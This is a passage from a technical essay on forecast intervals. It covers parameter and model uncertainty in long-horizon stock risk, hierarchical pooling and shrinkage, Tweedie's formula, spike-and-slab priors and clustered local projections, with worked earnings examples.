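Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch (2015), in *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, reanalysed the same annual data with a different prior for the shocks. They found that variance per year falls with the horizon for about 30 years, then starts to rise, but is still below the one-year level at 50 years. Their main analysis leaves out the predictors, arguing that extra information can only reduce the variance. This is true on average but not for every data set, though the results were similar when they included the predictors. They also tried Pástor and Stambaugh's priors in the model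 without predictors. The versions that imposed mean reversion again gave a falling variance, so the prior for the shocks does not by itself explain the disagreement.

The answer depends heavily on how persistent expected returns are, and Carvalho and colleagues found that the data contain little information about this. When they fixed the persistence coefficient above about 0.94, stocks became riskier at long horizons. At 0.945, the 95% interval for the expected return 30 years ahead ran from −6.5% to 19%, compared with −3% to 15% when they estimated the coefficient. They regard such high persistence as an unusual belief that the data do not support. In Pástor and Stambaugh's study, the coefficient's posterior peaks at about 0.9, close enough to 0.94 for modest differences in the prior to matter.

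Other researchers have used economic theory to supply the missing information. *When Are Stocks Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Jondeau, Zhang and Zhu, 2020) assumes that the expected return on stocks never falls below the return on safe assets. This restriction reduced uncertainty about future returns enough to make stocks less volatile at long horizons. *Are stocks riskier over the long run?* (Avramov, Cederburg and Lučivjanská, 2018) derives priors from three theories of how investors value stocks. Two of them, habit formation and prospect theory, strengthened the evidence for mean reversion and made stocks look safer over long horizons. The third, in which economic growth has persistent risks, made them look riskier.

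Two centuries contain only six complete, non-overlapping 30-year periods, so past returns provide little direct evidence on the coverage of 30-year intervals. The studies support the narrower conclusion that treating estimated parameters as exact understates long-run risk. Whether accounting for parameter uncertainty makes stocks riskier per year at long horizons than at short ones depends on the prior and the model. In *Strategic asset allocation for long-term investors*, parameter uncertainty raised the long-run volatility of stocks, bills and bonds by the same factor, so it had much less influence on the choice between them.

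### Uncertainty about the form of the model

The split into shock and parameter uncertainty assumes that the form of the model is correct. If the forecaster considers several models, the law of total variance adds another term. Let w_k be the posterior probability of model k, f_k its point forecast and V_k its predictive variance, which already includes shocks and parameter uncertainty. With f̄ for the weighted average of the point forecasts,

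Var(y_new | data) = Σ w_k V_k + Σ w_k (f_k − f̄)²

The second sum measures how far the models' forecasts differ, and it can grow quickly with the horizon. Suppose a random walk has risen by 0.5σ per year, where σ is the standard deviation of its yearly shocks, and we think it equally likely that this growth will continue or that it has just ended. The two forecasts are 0.5σ apart after one year and 10σ apart after 20. The extra variance is a quarter of the squared gap, which is 0.06σ² after one year and 25σ² after 20. The accumulated shocks contribute 20σ² over the same 20 years. Past data cannot show which forecast is right, because both models describe the same past growth.

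This calculation covers only the models on the forecaster's list. Pástor and Stambaugh averaged over eight models, one for each subset of their three predictors, and found that the variance per year at 50 years was 1.24 times the one-year figure. All eight models assume constant parameters. In *Predictability of stock returns and asset allocation under structural breaks*, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2011) allowed the parameters to change abruptly, both in the past and in the future. They found several such breaks in models based on the dividend yield or a short-term interest rate, and concluded that this instability is a very important source of risk for long-term investors.

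Forecasts of AI progress provide a recent example. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that each system can complete half of the time. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data fitted four trend shapes, including one that levels off and two that accelerate. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so an interval based on only one of them leaves out much of the uncertainty. The author adds that the credible intervals are too narrow even within each model, because the analysis treats the average human time for each task as known. In a note from March 2026, METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. One attempt to correct for this noise lowers the estimates for the leading systems by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

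## How does pooling narrow an interval, and by how much at most?

In the normal model, knowing how other workers' earnings levels are distributed narrows a worker's interval as much as a fixed number of extra years of that worker's own earnings would. This knowledge reduces parameter uncertainty but not shock uncertainty. The gain for next year's earnings is therefore small if the forecaster already knows the size of the shocks. It is much larger if the forecaster has to estimate that size from five observations, or forecasts many years ahead.

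### Combining one history with the group

Suppose for now that we know σ², m and τ². The true mean of unit i, μ_i, comes from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The average of the unit's T observations, ȳ_i, is normal around μ_i with variance σ²/T. Multiplying the two densities gives a posterior for μ_i proportional to

exp{−½ [T(ȳ_i − μ_i)²/σ² + (μ_i − m)²/τ²]}

Completing the square in μ_i turns this into a normal density with

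posterior variance = 1 / (T/σ² + 1/τ²)

posterior mean = [(T/σ²) ȳ_i + (1/τ²) m] / (T/σ² + 1/τ²)

The reciprocal of a variance is a *precision*. The unit's own data have precision T/σ², the group has precision 1/τ², and the posterior precision is their sum. The posterior mean is an average of ȳ_i and m, weighted by the same two precisions. Adding next year's shock gives the predictive variance:

Var(y_new | data) = σ² + 1 / (T/σ² + 1/τ²)

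This formula is for a single worker and a normal prior with variance τ². As τ² grows without limit, the second term approaches σ²/T, the case of no pooling. As τ² approaches zero, the second term vanishes and every worker has the mean m, the case of complete pooling.

Charles Stein showed in 1956 that, for three or more means, other estimators have a lower total squared error than the separate sample averages. Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, derived the weighted average above from *exchangeability*, the assumption that shuffling the units' labels would not change the forecaster's prior opinion. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed that estimating τ² from the panel gives a Stein-type estimator. They used it to predict the batting averages of 18 baseball players, with less than a third of the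 squared error of the players' separate averages.

### What the group is worth in observations

Multiplying the top and bottom of the posterior variance by σ² gives

σ² / (T + σ²/τ²)

Without pooling, the posterior variance is σ²/T. Pooling therefore reduces the variance as much as σ²/τ² extra observations of the unit itself would. In the running example, σ²/τ² is 1/0.2 = 5, so a five-year record with pooling gives the same variance as a ten-year record without it. If the workers' true levels were twice as spread out, with a standard deviation of about $3,600 instead of $1,800, pooling would add the equivalent of only 1.25 years.

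Medical statisticians call this number the *effective sample size* of a prior. In *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes*, Neuenschwander, Weber and colleagues (2019) describe a trial of the drug secukinumab for a chronic inflammatory disease. The investigators used placebo results from eight earlier trials, so they could give the placebo to only six patients and the drug to 24. Neuenschwander and colleagues note that such a prior has an effective sample size smaller than the number of earlier patients, because the trials differ from one another.

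The number of units does not appear in σ²/τ². A larger panel tells the forecaster more about m and τ², but even perfect knowledge of both leaves this worker's own level uncertain, with variance τ². If we know σ² and τ² and estimate m from the other N − 1 units, the prior variance for μ_i is

τ² + (τ² + σ²/T) / (N − 1)

Ten other workers with five years each supply 50 observations, which are worth 4.2 observations of the worker being forecast. A thousand other workers supply 5,000, and these are worth 4.99.

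### Next year's earnings when the shock size is known

With T = 5 and σ² = 1, the predictive variance is 1.2 without pooling and 1.1 with it. The half-width of the 90% interval falls by about 4%, from 1.80 to 1.73. Pooling cannot reduce it below 1.645, the half-width when μ_i is known exactly.

Pooling narrows the interval from $14,400 to $13,800, and cannot narrow it below $13,200. It also moves the interval. If the group's average level is $48,000 and the worker's own is $52,000, the forecast is $50,000, halfway between them, because the two precisions are equal. The 90% interval then runs from $43,100 to $56,900, compared with $44,800 to $59,200 without pooling, so the centre moves by $2,000 while the width changes by only $600.

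The next table repeats the comparison for other lengths of history, still with τ² = 0.2.

| T | Half-width, no pooling | Half-width, partial pooling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no interval | 1.80 | |
| 1 | 2.33 | 1.78 | 24% |
| 2 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 13% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 4% |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.70 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 1.69 | 1.68 | 0.5% |

Once the forecaster knows the group, increasing a worker's history from no observations to 20 narrows the pooled interval by only 7%. The longer history has a much larger effect on the interval's centre, which moves from m to a point that depends mostly on the worker's own record.

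The first row describes a worker with no history, such as someone who has just joined the panel. A forecaster has no basis for an interval without pooling, but with pooling the best forecast is m and the predictive variance is σ² + τ², or 1.2. The variance is also 1.2 for a worker with five years of earnings and no pooling, because the group here provides exactly as much information about a worker as five of that worker's own observations.

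Economists use the same result for new statistical series. Clark and Huber (2026), in *Clustered Local Projections for Short and Ultra-Short Time Series*, estimate how 43 American price measures respond to supply-chain and oil shocks. Some begin in 1959, while others have as few as 33 usable observations at the longest horizon. If a series is too short to provide any observations at some horizon, their model takes its response there from the distribution of similar series.

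### Pooling the size of the shocks

Now suppose σ is unknown but the same for all workers. Each worker's deviations from their own average then help estimate σ, so N workers provide N(T − 1) degrees of freedom instead of T − 1. The forecaster averages the workers' sample variances and uses the t distribution with N(T − 1) degrees of freedom.

The table shows the effect of pooling only the variance, while still estimating each worker's mean from that worker's own five years. Half-widths are in units of the pooled standard deviation.

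| Workers in the panel | Degrees of freedom | Half-width of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.34 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.84 |
| 25 | 100 | 1.82 |
| Very many | Very many | 1.80 |

Five workers are enough to get more than four fifths of the gain from pooling the variance. Pooling the means as well reduces the half-width to 1.73 in a large panel. For a worker with s = 1, pooling both narrows the interval by 26%, and almost nine tenths of that reduction comes from pooling the variance.

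Because s averages slightly less than σ over many five-year histories, the average reduction is smaller, at 21%.

These figures depend on all workers having the same shock variance. If some workers have steady salaries and others live on commission, a forecaster can give the variances a common distribution too and pool them partially. Clark and Huber compute their intervals from variances pooled within groups of similar series, because variance estimates from a single short series are extremely noisy.

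### Where the gains are larger

Pooling helps most with parameters that are hard to estimate from a unit's own history and strongly affect the forecast, such as a time trend. The five-year trend forecast has a variance of 2.1σ², of which 0.9σ² comes from the uncertain slope, so with σ known to be $4,000 its 90% interval is $19,100 wide. If the average trend is known from the panel, and workers' true trends differ from it with a standard deviation of $400 a year, the variance from the slope falls to 0.08σ². Pooling the slopes alone therefore narrows the interval by 22%, to $14,900.

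A long horizon has a similar effect. Consider again the random walk with drift. If the drifts of different units have variance τ² around a known mean, the predictive variance h periods ahead is

hσ² [1 + h / (T + σ²/τ²)]

When T = h = 20 and τ² = σ²/20, the group provides as much information about the drift as 20 observations. Pooling then reduces the variance from 40σ² to 30σ² and makes the interval 13% narrower. Knowing the drift exactly would reduce the variance to 20σ², so pooling removes half of the parameter variance. With the same T and τ², pooling narrows the interval by only 1% one period ahead and by 20% at 50 periods. The reduction approaches 29%, or 1 − √(20/40), at very long horizons.

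The same holds for averages over many years. If σ is known, pooling narrows the 90% interval for the worker's average earnings over the next 20 years by 23%, from $6,600 to $5,100.

Monthly employment data for the 50 US states fit this pattern. *Forecasting Related Time Series* (Müller and Watson, 2025) compares Bayesian autoregressions that treat each state separately with ones that pool the coefficients and shock variances across states. Pooling lowered the typical error of the point forecasts by about 2% at one month, 5% at three months and 6% at six, but it made no difference at any of these horizons for industrial production in 16 European countries.

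### The cost of not knowing the group

In practice the forecaster has to estimate m and τ² from the panel. Chaudhuri and colleagues show how to apply the law of total variance more than once, so that each level of a model gets its own term. With σ² known, this gives

Var(y_new | data) = σ² + E[Var(μ_i | m, τ², data) | data] + Var(E[μ_i | m, τ², data] | data)

The last term is the uncertainty added by not knowing the hyperparameters m and τ². It measures how far the centre of the forecast would move between their plausible values.

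Each unit's average is normally distributed around m with variance τ² + σ²/T, which is 0.4 in the running example. With a vague prior, the posterior variance of m is therefore 0.4/N. In the forecast for a worker with five years of data, m has a weight of one half, so uncertainty about m alone adds (1/2)² × 0.4/N = 0.1/N to the forecast variance. For a new worker, m has a weight of one, and the addition is 0.4/N.

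Efron and Morris give a formula for how much estimating τ² with Stein's method adds to the average squared error when m is known. In the running example, it adds 0.2/N. Together, the unknown m and τ² add about 0.3/N to the average squared forecast error. With 100 workers, this is negligible. With ten, it raises the error from 1.10 to 1.13, which corresponds to an interval about 1.4% wider. With three, it raises the error to 1.20, which cancels the entire benefit of pooling the means.

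Units differ widely around the average. Suppose m is known and, after seeing a small panel, the forecaster thinks τ² is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.8. If τ² is 0.05, a worker's own average gets a weight of 0.2 and the posterior variance of μ_i is 0.04. If τ² is 0.8, the weight is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16. The average of the two variances is 0.10, the same as if τ² were known to be 0.2. But the two values of τ² also give different centres. For a worker whose average is a distance d from m, the centres are 0.6d apart, which adds 0.09d² to the variance.

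For a worker whose average earnings are close to the group's, uncertainty about τ² then adds almost nothing to the parameter variance. For one whose average is $4,000 away, so that d = 1, the parameter variance is 0.19 instead of 0.10. Beyond about $4,200, the parameter variance exceeds 0.20, and the predictive variance is larger than it would be without pooling. The forecaster cannot tell whether such a worker's long-run average is really that far from the group's or the five observed years were unusual.

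### Panels with very few units

Small panels can leave τ² this uncertain. The simplest estimate of τ² subtracts the sampling variance, 0.2, from the observed variance of the workers' averages. With only five workers, that observed variance is below 0.2 in 26% of panels, even though the true τ² is 0.2. The estimate is then negative, and a forecaster who sets it to zero will pool completely. With 20 workers, this happens in about 4% of panels.

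Averaging over a posterior for τ² avoids relying on a single estimate, but with few units the result depends on the prior. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) examines a prior that is flat in τ. With one or two units, the posterior puts all its weight on infinitely large values of τ, so there is no pooling. At least three units are needed for a usable posterior, and even with four or five, its long right tail can lead the forecaster to overestimate τ and pool too little.

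Another popular choice, an inverse-gamma prior for τ² with very small parameters, looks uninformative but can strongly constrain the result. Gelman illustrates this with data on test coaching in eight schools. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) reports simulations in which inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals than half-t priors (the positive half of a t distribution), with similar coverage. The half-t priors usually gave less biased estimates of the standard deviation. In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman favours the positive half of a normal distribution, which has a lighter tail than a half-t and so gives less weight to very large values of τ.

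Uncertainty about τ² limits how much a unit can borrow from other units, particularly when its own data disagree with the group. *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation* (Röver and Friede, 2020) shows this with two clinical studies, one of 25 patients and one of 400. If the true effects were identical, the small study would get a weight of only 6% in the estimate of its own effect. With a half-normal prior for τ, it gets at least 29% whatever the data are. The weight is lowest when the two results coincide. As they move apart, larger values of τ become more probable, and the weight rises to 38% and then 63% in the paper's examples.

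### Why pooling sometimes widens an interval

More information should reduce uncertainty, and on average it does. Let D_i be one worker's record and D_others the records of everyone else. The law of total variance gives

Var(y_new | D_i) = E[Var(y_new | D_i, D_others) | D_i] + Var(E[y_new | D_i, D_others] | D_i)

The left side is the variance before the forecaster looks at the other records. The first term on the right is the expected variance afterwards. It cannot be larger than the left side, because the last term, the variance of the new centre, cannot be negative. In the running example with a large panel, the three quantities are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.1. Before seeing the other workers' records, the forecaster expects the centre to move by an unknown amount with variance 0.1, and the predictive variance falls by that same 0.1.

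The average here is over all the data the forecaster thinks the others might supply, assuming the model is right. For a particular set of records, the variance can go up. Cook (2026) explains in *Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* that this never happens in a normal model with known variances, because the reduction is the same whatever value the new observation takes. A surprising value moves the centre further but does not affect the width.

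With counts, by contrast, more data can increase the posterior variance. In *Posterior variance*, Cook (2026) notes that for Poisson data the uncertainty about the rate rises with every event and falls as time passes without one. For the worker with nine sick days in five years, the posterior variance of the rate is 0.28. A sixth year with one sick day lowers it to 0.22, but a sixth year with five raises it to 0.31. Heavy-tailed models can have the same property. *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) gives the example of a t distribution with few degrees of freedom, where an extreme observation is evidence of a large variance.

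In a panel of earnings, pooling most often widens an interval when a worker's few observations happen to vary little. Suppose that every worker has shocks with a standard deviation of $4,000, but one worker's last five years had a sample standard deviation of only $2,000. Without pooling, this worker's 90% interval is $9,300 wide. Pooling widens it to $13,800 because the other workers' shocks are usually larger. With five years of data and a common σ, pooling widens the interval for any worker whose sample standard deviation is below about $2,950, which is about 30% of workers.

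The wider, pooled interval is the better forecast for workers with steady histories. If σ is $4,000 for everyone, their unpooled interval, which is $9,300 wide, contains next year's earnings only about 71% of the time. Workers with turbulent histories get intervals that are too wide without pooling. Pooling the variance gives both groups intervals of the same width.

This argument holds only if the calm years were luck. A civil servant on a fixed pay scale may truly have smaller shocks than a salesperson, in which case the pooled interval is too wide for the civil servant and too narrow for the salesperson. Five observations are little evidence of whether a particular worker's calm years reflect luck or smaller shocks, but we can use the whole panel to test whether the sample variances differ by more than chance would produce.

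## How does a model learn how much to pool?

The normal model pulls every worker's estimate towards the group by the same fraction, which depends on τ². The forecaster has to learn τ² from the panel. The true levels also may not follow a bell curve. Most workers might earn about the same while a few earn far more, or workers might fall into two separate groups. Econometricians have several ways to estimate the common distribution, and the choice affects both the centre and the width of a unit's interval.

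### One estimate of the group, or many

A panel contains information about τ² because the workers' averages are more spread out than shocks alone would make them. Each average is normally distributed around m with variance τ² + σ²/T. Multiplying these densities over all N workers gives the *marginal likelihood*, which measures how well each pair of m and τ² fits the averages.

In *empirical Bayes*, the forecaster chooses the values of m and τ² that together have the highest marginal likelihood. If σ² is known, the estimate of m is the mean of the workers' averages, and the estimate of τ² is essentially the subtraction estimate from the previous section. The forecaster then computes each worker's interval as if these estimates were the true values.

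*Full Bayes* gives m and τ² a prior distribution and averages over their posterior. To simulate one outcome, the forecaster draws a pair of values for m and τ² from that posterior, then draws the worker's μ_i given that pair and the worker's own record, and then draws next year's shock. Empirical Bayes plugs in the same point estimates of m and τ² every time, so its interval accounts for uncertainty about μ_i but not about these hyperparameters.

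This omission can matter when there are very few units. Suppose a panel has five workers and the estimate of τ² is zero, although the true value is 0.2. The 90% empirical Bayes interval for a new worker is then the estimated mean plus or minus 1.645. The actual forecast variance is 1.28, made up of 1 for the shock, 0.2 for differences between workers and 0.08 for error in the estimated mean, so the interval covers only 85% of outcomes. With 100 workers, the effect is negligible.

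Liu argues that full Bayes is better in principle for forecasting a whole distribution, because empirical Bayes leaves out uncertainty about the estimated common distribution. The argument is stronger when that distribution has a flexible shape, since the model must then estimate much more than two numbers from the panel.

### Tweedie's formula: point forecasts without the distribution

A forecaster who only needs a point forecast can avoid estimating the distribution of true levels. Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2020), in *Forecasting with Dynamic Panel Data Models*, do this with Tweedie's formula, which bears the name of the statistician Maurice Tweedie, although the astronomer Arthur Eddington had derived it earlier. For the worker's constant-level model, the formula is

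E[μ_i | ȳ_i] = ȳ_i + (σ²/T) × d ln p(ȳ_i)/dȳ_i

Here p is the density of the observed averages across the panel. To derive the formula, write π for the unknown distribution of true levels and φ for the normal density of an average around its true level:

p(ȳ) = ∫ φ(ȳ | μ) π(μ) dμ

Differentiating φ with respect to ȳ multiplies it by (μ − ȳ)T/σ². The derivative of p is therefore

p′(ȳ) = (T/σ²) ∫ (μ − ȳ) φ(ȳ | μ) π(μ) dμ = (T/σ²) p(ȳ) (E[μ | ȳ] − ȳ)

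Dividing by p(ȳ) and rearranging gives the formula. It no longer contains π, so the forecaster needs only the density of the averages, which are observable.

The correction moves each estimate towards values where averages are more common. In the running example with normally distributed levels, p is normal with variance 0.4, so the correction is −0.2(ȳ_i − m)/0.4, which moves the estimate halfway to m, as before.

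The results differ when the levels are not normal. Suppose half of all workers have true levels near $40,000 and half near $56,000, with a standard deviation of about $900 within each group. The worker who averaged $52,000 almost certainly belongs to the upper group, and Tweedie's formula raises the estimate to $55,200. Assuming a normal distribution with the same overall mean and variance would lower the estimate from $52,000 to $51,800, because it pulls every estimate towards the overall mean of $48,000, even though almost no worker's true level is near there.

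An earlier draft, Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2017), describes two ways to estimate p. One assumes a normal distribution and maximises the marginal likelihood. The other is a kernel density estimate, which places a small bell curve on each unit's estimate and adds them up. It can have several peaks, but it needs many units, especially if p also depends on several characteristics of each unit.

For a series in which past outcomes help predict the next one, the forecast takes four steps:

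1. Estimate the persistence ρ and the shock variance from the whole panel.
2. Subtract ρ times the previous outcome from each outcome, and average what remains. This gives a noisy estimate of the unit's intercept.
3. Add the Tweedie correction, using the joint density of these estimates and the units' starting values.
4. Add ρ times the latest outcome.

The starting values enter at step 3 because units that start high may also have high intercepts. Economists call a model that allows for this a *correlated random effects* model.

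Liu and colleagues compare this forecast with that of an "oracle", a hypothetical forecaster who knows ρ, the shock variance and the distribution of the intercepts, but not any particular unit's intercept. As N grows, the forecast's extra squared error becomes negligible relative to the part of the oracle's error that comes from not knowing the intercepts. This standard is demanding because it excludes the error from shocks, which is usually most of the total. In the running example, not knowing the intercepts accounts for only 0.1 of the oracle's total error of 1.1.

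The method is less useful for intervals. Differentiating the density a second time does give a posterior variance:

Var(μ_i | ȳ_i) = σ²/T + (σ²/T)² × d² ln p(ȳ_i)/dȳ_i²

In the running example this is 0.2 − 0.04/0.4 = 0.1, the same as in the normal model. But the curvature of an estimated density is much noisier than its slope. A variance also does not determine the ends of an interval when the distribution is skewed or has two peaks. Liu concludes that the shortcut is unsuitable for density forecasts, and instead estimates the distribution of the unit parameters directly.

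### Letting the distribution take almost any shape

In Liu's model of young firms, a firm's performance depends on its previous performance, a constant "skill" λ_i and a shock. The skills come from a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions, each with its own mean, variance and weight. Such a mixture can approximate distributions with skew, heavy tails or several peaks.

The weights come from repeatedly breaking a stick of length one. The first curve gets a random fraction of the stick, the second gets a random fraction of what remains, and so on. A parameter α controls the size of the fractions. With α = 1, the first three curves get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 on average. As α approaches zero, one curve gets almost the whole stick and the model reduces to a single normal distribution. Liu estimates α along with the other parameters, so the complexity of the distribution depends partly on the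 panel data.

Two extensions make the model more realistic. The first lets the shock variance differ between firms and gives it its own flexible distribution, so the model partially pools the variances. The second lets both distributions depend on a firm's starting condition, such as its size in the first year. The centre of each normal curve then changes linearly with starting size, and the weights change more flexibly.

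Liu's published 2023 article proves that, when shocks are normal and have the same variance for all units, the density forecasts converge to the oracle's as N grows. A 2020 draft stated the result for unequal variances as well. The distance in the theorem is the area between the two density curves. If that area is ε, the two forecasts' probabilities for any interval differ by at most ε/2, so the coverage of the intervals also approaches the oracle's. The number of periods stays fixed, so estimates of individual skills never converge, and the oracle's intervals include this remaining uncertainty.

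A flexible common distribution helps less when each unit's own history is more informative. In Liu's simplest simulations, with 1,000 units and six periods, the sampling variance of a unit's estimated skill was about 0.04 when persistence was known, compared with a between-unit variance of 1. When the skills had two separate peaks, the oracle gave the actual outcome a density 53% higher than complete pooling did, 4% higher than no pooling, 3.5% higher than a normal distribution and 0.6% higher than the flexible one. Six observations were enough to estimate most units' skills accurately, so the shape of the common distribution made little difference. When all units had the same skill, the oracle's advantage over no pooling rose to 11%, while both the normal and the flexible distribution came within half a percent of the oracle.

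#### Forecasting the size of young firms

Liu applied the model to the Kauffman Firm Survey, which followed 4,928 American firms founded in 2004. Liu estimated it on data up to 2010 from the 503 firms with long enough records, then forecast the logarithm of each firm's employment in 2011. The effect of research and development could also differ between firms. The best model let the firms' coefficients, but not their shock variances, depend on starting size. The next table shows how much higher a density it gave the actual outcomes than each alternative did, as a geometric average over firms.

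| Alternative model | Advantage of the best model |
|---|---|
| Complete pooling | 32% |
| No pooling of firm-specific parameters | 31% |
| Flexible coefficients, same shock variance for all firms | 25% |
| Normal distribution of coefficients, unequal shock variances | 13% |
| Flexible, but unrelated to starting size | 4% |
| Flexible, with shock variances also related to starting size | 1% |

Letting shock variances differ improved the forecasts much more than linking the coefficients to starting size. This fits the earlier result that, when histories are short, an unknown variance widens the interval more than an unknown mean does.

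To check calibration, Liu computed the probability that each forecast gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. With calibrated forecasts, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were close to even for both the best model and no pooling, so no pooling probably scored poorly because its forecasts were too spread out rather than poorly calibrated. Under complete pooling, too many outcomes fell near the middle of their forecasts, which suggests that the intervals were too wide. Complete pooling has the least parameter uncertainty, but it overestimates the shock variance because it treats lasting differences between firms as shocks.

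Ignoring these differences also distorts the estimate of persistence. If some firms are permanently larger than others, a model with a single skill level can fit this only through a lasting effect of past size. The estimated persistence was 0.88 under complete pooling and 0.50 in the best model. The difference matters more for longer forecasts, because with a persistence of 0.88, a shock retains 60% of its effect after four years, compared with 6% at 0.50.

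These scores come from a single forecast year. The sample includes only firms with long enough records, so it leaves out most firms that closed early, whose outcomes would have been harder to predict.

### A core group and a few deviators

Most units might be identical in some respect while a few are very different. Moon and colleagues model this with a *spike-and-slab* prior. With probability 1 − q, a unit belongs to a core group and has exactly the core value of the parameter. With probability q, it is a deviator, and its difference from the core value comes from a normal distribution with variance v. Setting q = 0 gives complete pooling, and q = 1 gives the ordinary normal model.

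Let y_i be the unit's estimated distance from the core value, in units of its standard error. For a core unit, y_i is normal with variance 1, and for a deviator it is normal with variance 1 + v. Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio of these two densities gives the posterior odds that the unit is a deviator:

q*/(1 − q*) = [q/(1 − q)] × (1 + v)^(−1/2) × exp{½ y_i² v/(1 + v)}

If the unit is a deviator, the best estimate of its distance is y_i v/(1 + v). If it belongs to the core, the distance is zero. The posterior mean is therefore q* y_i v/(1 + v).

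In the running example, suppose that 80% of workers have the same true level and that the other 20% differ from it with a standard deviation of $4,000. The between-unit variance is then still 0.2. The standard error of a five-year average is about $1,800, so q = 0.2 and v = 5.

A typical worker's average might be $900 from the core level, so y_i = 0.5. The posterior odds that this worker is a deviator are 0.25 × 0.408 × 1.11 = 0.113, which is a probability of 10%. For an extreme worker whose average is $7,200 from the core level, y_i = 4. The last factor is then 786, so the odds are 80 to 1 and the probability is 99%. The table also includes a third worker between these two.

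| | Typical | In between | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average's distance from the core | $900 | $4,000 | $7,200 |
| Probability of being a deviator | 10% | 45% | 99% |
| Estimated true distance, spike-and-slab | $80 | $1,500 | $5,900 |
| Estimated true distance, normal model | $450 | $2,000 | $3,600 |
| Width of 90% interval, spike-and-slab | $13,300 | $14,700 | $14,400 |
| Width of 90% interval, normal model | $13,800 | $13,800 | $13,800 |

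The spike-and-slab model moves the typical worker's estimate almost all the way to the group but moves the extreme worker's much less. The typical worker's interval is nearly as narrow as if the true level were known, and the extreme worker's is about as wide as it would be without pooling. The worker in between has the widest interval, because the data are consistent with a true level either at the core value or about $3,300 away from it.

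#### Learning the share of deviators

The example takes q and v as known, but Moon and colleagues estimate them from the panel with a fully Bayesian method. Their simulation randomly labels each unit as core or deviator according to its posterior odds, draws new values of q and v given those labels, and repeats this many times. If most estimates lie close together and a few are far away, the draws settle on a small q and a large v. If the estimates are spread widely and evenly, the draws settle on a q near 1.

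The model can use a separate q for each kind of parameter. In one panel of 82 earners, almost everyone had the same persistence, while the shock variances differed across the whole panel. For the level and growth of earnings, the 90% interval for q ran from 0 to 0.84. An empirical Bayes forecast would have replaced this range with a single value.

The simulations used 100 artificial panels, each with 500 units and eight periods. Each unit's outcome depended on an intercept and its previous outcome, and both coefficients could deviate from the core. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated intercepts when deviating intercepts had a variance of 0.5. The oracle here uses the true q, v and core values.

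| True q | Spike-and-slab | Complete pooling (q = 0) | Normal model (q = 1) | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.691 | 0.070 | 0.048 |
| 0.4 | 0.093 | 1.194 | 0.108 | 0.088 |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 1.537 | 0.144 | 0.126 |
| 0.8 | 0.174 | 1.750 | 0.175 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.204 | 1.945 | 0.202 | 0.188 |

When a fifth of the units were deviators, the spike-and-slab model's error was 29% lower than the normal model's. The advantage shrank as q rose, and when all units were deviators the two models were about equally accurate. Learning q from the panel therefore reduced accuracy very little, even when one of the simpler models was correct.

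Complete pooling was by far the worst choice unless all units were the same. At q = 0.2, the true intercepts had a variance of only 0.1, so a good estimate of the average intercept would have had an error of about 0.1 for the typical panel, but the actual error was 0.691. Complete pooling also forces all units to have the same persistence, and the deviators distorted the estimates of both the common intercept and the common persistence.

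In a second set of simulations, the shock variances also differed across units. When every unit was a deviator, the spike-and-slab model had an intercept error of 0.224 if it assumed equal variances and 0.198 if it allowed them to differ. Assuming equal variances gives noisy units too much weight and steady units too little, which worsens the point estimates as well as the intervals.

These figures describe errors in estimated parameters, not the coverage of forecast intervals. The artificial panels also came from the spike-and-slab model, which gives that model an advantage.

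### Clusters of similar series

A panel can also contain several groups, each with its own typical behaviour. Clark and Huber sort series into clusters and pool mainly within them. Their intervals are for how prices respond to economic shocks, not for future prices. Much like an interval for μ_i alone, an interval for a response includes parameter uncertainty but no uncertainty about next month's shocks. Pooling can therefore narrow it much more than it could narrow a forecast interval.

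For each series and each horizon h, a regression relates the outcome h months after a shock to the size of the shock and some control variables. The coefficient on the shock is the response. Economists call this method *local projections*. The model then combines the regressions at three levels:

1. Each series has its own response at each horizon, which its own data help to estimate.
2. The responses in a cluster come from a normal distribution around the cluster's mean. The model groups series by their responses at all horizons together, not by industry.
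3. The cluster means come from a normal distribution around a mean for the whole panel, so a series that is alone in its cluster can still borrow from the others.

The forecaster sets an upper limit of eight clusters. A prior on the cluster sizes favours leaving some clusters empty, so the panel data largely determine how many the model uses. The model also averages over uncertainty about which series belong together.

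The estimate for a series is again a precision-weighted average, this time of the series' own regression estimate and its cluster's mean. If the cluster provides as much information as 100 observations of the series itself, the series' own estimate gets a weight of 83% for a series with 500 observations and 25% for one with 33. Short series therefore rely more on the cluster mean, which is estimated mostly from the long series in the cluster.

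Clark and Huber tested the model on artificial panels resembling American monthly data. Each panel had 80 series in four groups. Half the series were 500 months long and the rest were much shorter. The table compares the clustered model with separate regressions for each series. The ranges cover average results for short, medium and long horizons, up to 24 months.

| Length of series | Error relative to separate regressions | Coverage of 90% intervals, separate | Coverage of 90% intervals, clustered |
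|---|---|---|---|
| 25–60 months | 0.10–0.24 | 25–47% | 63–85% |
| 100–150 months | 0.47–0.55 | 66–81% | 95–97% |
| 500 months | 1.05–1.07 | 83–89% | 81–86% |

For series of 100 to 150 months, clustering roughly halved the average error. At long horizons, it raised coverage from about two thirds to the intended 90% or somewhat higher. The longest series lost a little accuracy because the model pulled them slightly towards their neighbours. For the shortest series, separate regressions were possible for only 19% of the combinations of series and horizon, so the comparison for those series is rough.

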